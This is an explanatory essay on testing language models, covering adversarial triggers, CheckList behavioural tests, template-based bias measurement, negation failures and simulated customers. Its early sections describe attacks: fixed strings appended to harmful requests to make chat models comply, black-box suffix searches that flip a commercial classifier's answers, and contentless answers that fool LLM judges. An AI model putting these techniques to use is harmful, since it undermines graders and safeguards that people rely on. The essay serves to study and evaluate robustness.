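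They also checked whether the models could extract a fact from a given sentence. BERT was right 90.73% of the time, but only 56.43% after the researchers replaced the facts with false ones, so a large part of its success had come from memory.

The prompts are hard to interpret. The best one for film reviews contained the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". *Prompt Waywardness* (2022), which Singh co-authored, gives a further reason for caution. It studied prompts made of raw numbers and found some that performed within 2% of the best even though the nearest words described a different task.

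### Do triggers still work on newer models?

Wallace and colleagues attacked models from 2019 or earlier, and each except GPT-2 did only one task. Building a trigger required access to a model's internals, and triggers transferred only partly to other models. The "who" trigger worked 48.3% of the time on BiDAF but 4.2% on the ELMo model. The GPT-2 trigger was nonsense text, so a person can't read an explanation in it as they can with "nobody" or "because".

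Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, made triggers for film reviews more fluent by penalising improbable word sequences, but they allowed the sentiment words that the 2019 study had excluded. One of their triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a model that classifies a review as negative when that phrase is added may not be making a mistake.

Later attacks on chat models, which add a fixed string to a harmful request so that the model complies, grew out of this work. The original method appears to have little effect on newer models. In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and average scores on nine benchmarks rose by 0.4 percentage points. But a newer search found one phrase for each model that cut scores by 40.2 points on average, so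 resistance to the old attack evidently did not indicate general robustness.

An attacker may no longer need a model's internals either. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They first hid common instructions in documents, such as telling the model what to answer, but this changed none of its correct answers in 10,240 tests. They then searched for short suffixes using only Jev's probabilities. One suffix per dataset flipped the answers for 43% of documents not used in the search, while a neutral note flipped none. A suffix from one task also flipped the answers for 90% to 100% of documents in five other tasks. Wallace and colleagues had left the search for triggers that work across tasks to future research.

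The effect on models that reason step by step looks smaller. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used a weaker model to find three irrelevant sentences, then added them to maths problems. DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% includes every problem where any of the three sentences caused an error. Individually, the sentences multiplied the error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. According to the abstract, a sentence about sleeping cats more than doubled the errors, but that sentence seems to be the one with a multiplier of 1.0.

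Language models that grade other models' work have made cruder mistakes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted answers with no content, such as a colon or the word "Solution", and asked models whether they matched a reference answer. The average acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama 3 70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These inputs replace the answer, whereas a trigger is added to it, but they too work across many questions. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

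Targeted training helps, at least against attacks that resemble the training examples. Zhao and colleagues trained a small judge on 20,000 empty openings labelled as wrong, along with 160,000 ordinary examples, and it accepted 0.1% of the empty answers. Most of the improvement probably came from the ordinary examples, since the starting model accepted 12.6% and a judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1%. Arockiaraj and colleagues had less success with training on triggers, which raised their classifier's accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. It also found that extra computing power helped attackers more than it helped defenders who trained on attacks, though the trend might eventually favour defenders of larger models.

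## How does CheckList test a model, and do such tests still matter?

CheckList is a method for testing language systems with many short, simple sentences, each written to probe one ability. Software engineers call this behavioural testing, which means checking a program's outputs for chosen inputs without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the practice to NLP because it is hard to tell from held-out accuracy where a model fails. Guestrin and Singh co-authored the paper, which won the best-paper award at ACL, the field's main conference. Like LIME, CheckList needs only black-box access, so outsiders can test a commercial model through its paid interface. Singh later wanted companies to involve such outsiders. Unlike triggers, most CheckList sentences are ones a customer might write.

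### Abilities and test types

The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities and whose columns are types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten abilities to start with, including vocabulary, names, negation, the order of events, fairness and tolerance of typing errors.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "I didn't love the food" negative. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. If someone tweets that they want an airline to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

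Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs from the same model, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either input. Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on unlabelled tweets to airlines and ignored changes in probability of 0.1 or less. The table shows part of the grid for Google's sentiment service. Each figure is a failure rate, the share of a test's cases on which the model didn't behave as expected.

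| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | no test |
| Negation | 76.4% | no test | no test |

### From a template to a failure rate

The negation test in the table uses the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester writes a list of words for each slot, and the software produces every combination. Suppose the negations are "didn't", "don't" and "can't say I", the verbs are "love", "like", "enjoy" and "recommend", and the things are "food", "flight", "service", "seat" and "crew". This gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, all of which should be negative. CheckList can also use a language model to suggest words for a slot. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester removes "regret".

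Suppose a classifier handles "didn't" and "don't" but ignores "can't say I". It gets 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 sentences wrong, a failure rate of 33%. If the tester adds two more negations that the classifier handles, the test grows to 100 sentences and the failure rate drops to 20%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The failure rate therefore depends on the tester's word lists, and it doesn't estimate how often the model will misclassify what real customers write. The usual standard error, about six percentage points for the original 60 sentences, would also be misleading, because it assumes independent cases and all 20 failures here have the same cause. The tester learns more from seeing that every failed sentence contains "can't say I" than from the failure rate.

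### What the tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. All three had trouble with negation. On sentences like "The food is not poor", Google's service failed 54.2% of the time, Amazon's 29.4% and Microsoft's 18.8%. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services failed 90% to 100% of the time.

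They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. These had correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark sentences containing a negation. Yet BERT failed on 84.8% of the CheckList sentences with a negation at the end, and on 74.0% of those with a digression in the middle, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". A review with "not" in it probably contains other words that indicate the verdict, so a model can often classify it correctly without understanding the negation.

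RoBERTa did much better on these two tests, failing 7.2% and 30.2% of the time. It failed on 95.4% of neutral sentences like "This aircraft is not private", but that result is hardly fair because its training data had only positive and negative labels, and the researchers counted a prediction as neutral when its probability fell in the middle third. The benchmark score was therefore much more misleading for BERT than for RoBERTa.

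The method also worked on other tasks. A version of BERT that answers questions about a passage scored 93.2 out of 100 on its benchmark. Given a text like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and the question "Who is a doctor?", it wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the text said that the woman was not a doctor, it wrongly picked her only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly picked the woman more often than the man. The difference shows that the model was relying on a stereotype as well as mishandling "not", which a single failure rate for negation would have hidden.

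### Does CheckList help people find bugs?

Bugs are harder to find in a model that its developers already test heavily, so Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and years of customer complaints. It thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Some of the tests were new to the researchers, such as those for hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negations like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and said it would adopt the method. This is encouraging, but the session had no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing with expert help might have found new bugs under any method.

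A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen practitioners spent two hours testing a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the template software.

| Mean per participant | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
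| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Significant bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list, which is just a page of suggestions. The templates produced far more cases but only 0.7 more bugs on average, and with six people in each group that difference could easily be chance. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted bugs rated 3 or above as significant. Because people who have been given a tool might rate their discoveries generously, the researchers had a new user, who had written no tests, rate the bugs again. The overall results were nearly identical, which is reassuring about the ratings, though one extra rater can't establish how much the bugs would matter to customers.

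### Passing a test, and rewording it

Failing a simple test shows that a model has a problem, at least on those sentences, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has none. All three commercial services correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". The same applies to every cell of the grid. RoBERTa failed only 2.6% of sentences like "The food is not poor", but that test alone would have missed its trouble with longer negations.

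Two years later, Singh and two colleagues found that even the direction of a result can depend on how the template is worded. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates that earlier researchers had used to measure bias, keeping the meaning similar. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation". A small group of NLP experts reviewed the changes. The researchers then ran both versions on RoBERTa models and compared the results for men and women.

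In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different verdict. Nine went from a significant bias in favour of men to no significant bias, three went from none to a bias in favour of men, and one reversed direction. In natural language inference, changing the template from the active to the passive voice reversed the gender gap, from 0.114 in one direction to 0.175 in the other. A shortage of cases did not cause this instability, because the original template had about two million filled-in versions, but they all had the same structure, like the 60 sentences above.

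In the third and starkest example, the researchers measured what share of positive traits a model associated more with men than with women. The share was 21.74% with "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", 66.52% when "was" replaced "is", and 6.09% with "can be described as". A researcher could have reported any of these figures as the model's bias. The past tense changes the meaning a little, but hardly enough to explain such a difference.

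This is a serious problem for comparisons between groups or models, where the conclusion may rest on a small gap. It matters less for CheckList's highest failure rates. When three services fail more than 90% of the sentences in a test, rewording the template might change the figure, but the failures still show a real weakness. The sensible remedy is to write several templates for each ability and report how much the results vary between them.

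### Arithmetic and the training text

Anyone testing a language model also has to consider what text it was trained on. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), which Singh co-authored, examined whether models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training text. The study used GPT-J-6B and two smaller models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, because their 800 GB of training text was public and the researchers could count the numbers in it.

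The models added and multiplied, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. In a harder version, the symbol "#" replaced the operation, and the model had to infer from examples whether it meant "plus" or "times". The models also converted units of time, such as hours to minutes. For each task, the researchers ranked the problems' terms by how often they appeared in the training text and calculated

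Δ = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the least common 10%.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between the most and least common first numbers (Δ) was 77.6 percentage points. The model must therefore have scored at least 77.6% with the most common numbers and at most 22.4% with the least common. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and Δ was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with 16 examples the model got every case right, so there was no gap.

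Razeghi and colleagues say they aren't making a causal claim. Round numbers like 10 and 20 are common in text and also easy to multiply, which could account for some of the gap. They concluded that the results cast doubt on how robustly the models reason, and that evaluations should take the training text into account. Murray reports in *Machine Learning ‘Street Talk’ Podcast Features Reality Check* that co-host Keith Duggar went further on a podcast with Singh and Razeghi, saying the paper "proves it's not doing reasoning". The paper doesn't prove that, because a model may apply a general procedure unreliably and do better with numbers that appear more often in its training text. Razeghi spoke more mildly of "serious concerns about the robustness of their reasoning capabilities".

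The study is now out of date on the general question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean and formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem. A model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written. But a model can prove theorems and still be unreliable at easy tasks, so the advice to check what it has seen before is still sound.

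### Behavioural tests on newer models

Researchers have since run CheckList's kind of test on a much larger scale. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Each test specified how two outputs should relate, as in an invariance or directional test. In one case, GPT-4 changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment" when the researchers paraphrased the input. The average failure rate was 18%, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a rate of up to 80% for some kinds of test.

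These figures should be discounted heavily, because when Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real. The rest were usually the fault of the test, since language is ambiguous and an automatic change can alter a sentence's meaning. Real failures can also be hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that a failed test in ordinary software leads to a particular place in the code, whereas the cause of a model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

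Negation has remained difficult. In *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023), GPT-2 scored 50% by giving the same answer every time, GPT-3 scored 61% and GPT-4 scored 78%. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

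The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although confidence might be expected to make an answer easier to exclude. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four open models and found that negation mostly works by suppressing the original answer and promoting another of the same type, such as "Paris". If the suppression is too weak, the model still answers "Madrid". But few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The result is a good reason to test negation in a real application, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often negation will fail there.

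Wording still affects models' accuracy too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". Singh and his colleagues had found the same kind of instability in templates for measuring bias.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, also tests the strongest models on easy questions. Its 544 questions cover such things as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following instructions, and come in 136 families of four closely related variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according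 to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Some of this drop comes from requiring several right answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time, and longer runs less often. The two scores are therefore compatible, but the lower one is more relevant to someone who wants to automate a task with many steps. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

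Simple tests still find errors in the best models, though often in different areas from those CheckList examined in 2020. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

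### Simulated customers

Single questions can't test an agent that has to hold a conversation and take actions. In τ-Bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, one language model plays the agent and another plays the customer. The agent succeeds if it makes the right changes to the shop's database and gives the customer the necessary information. Using a model as the customer is cheap, but it may not behave as a real customer would.

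In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study Singh co-authored, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

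That figure looks like a collapse, but the 18 tasks were not typical. The researchers had chosen three from each of six levels of difficulty, at which the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of five runs. The simulated average was therefore 50%, only about five points above the human one. The differences at each level were larger. To measure them, the researchers calculated

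Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the people. On tasks at the 60% level, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

Some of this gap may come from using five runs to define the levels. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. This can't explain the differences between groups of people, who all did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for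 the second group, with an average gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The simulated customers were also more polite than people, using words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9%. The agent was solely to blame for 48.9% of the failed simulated conversations and 24.5% of the failed human ones, because people more often misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. A developer who relied on the simulation might therefore work on the agent's mistakes and neglect its handling of confused customers.

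The study used one fairly old agent and only retail tasks, but a larger comparison supports its main finding. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start than people did, objected less when things went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. Better instructions may help a little. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customers to be less polite, the gap narrowed for some of the groups the simulation had represented worst.
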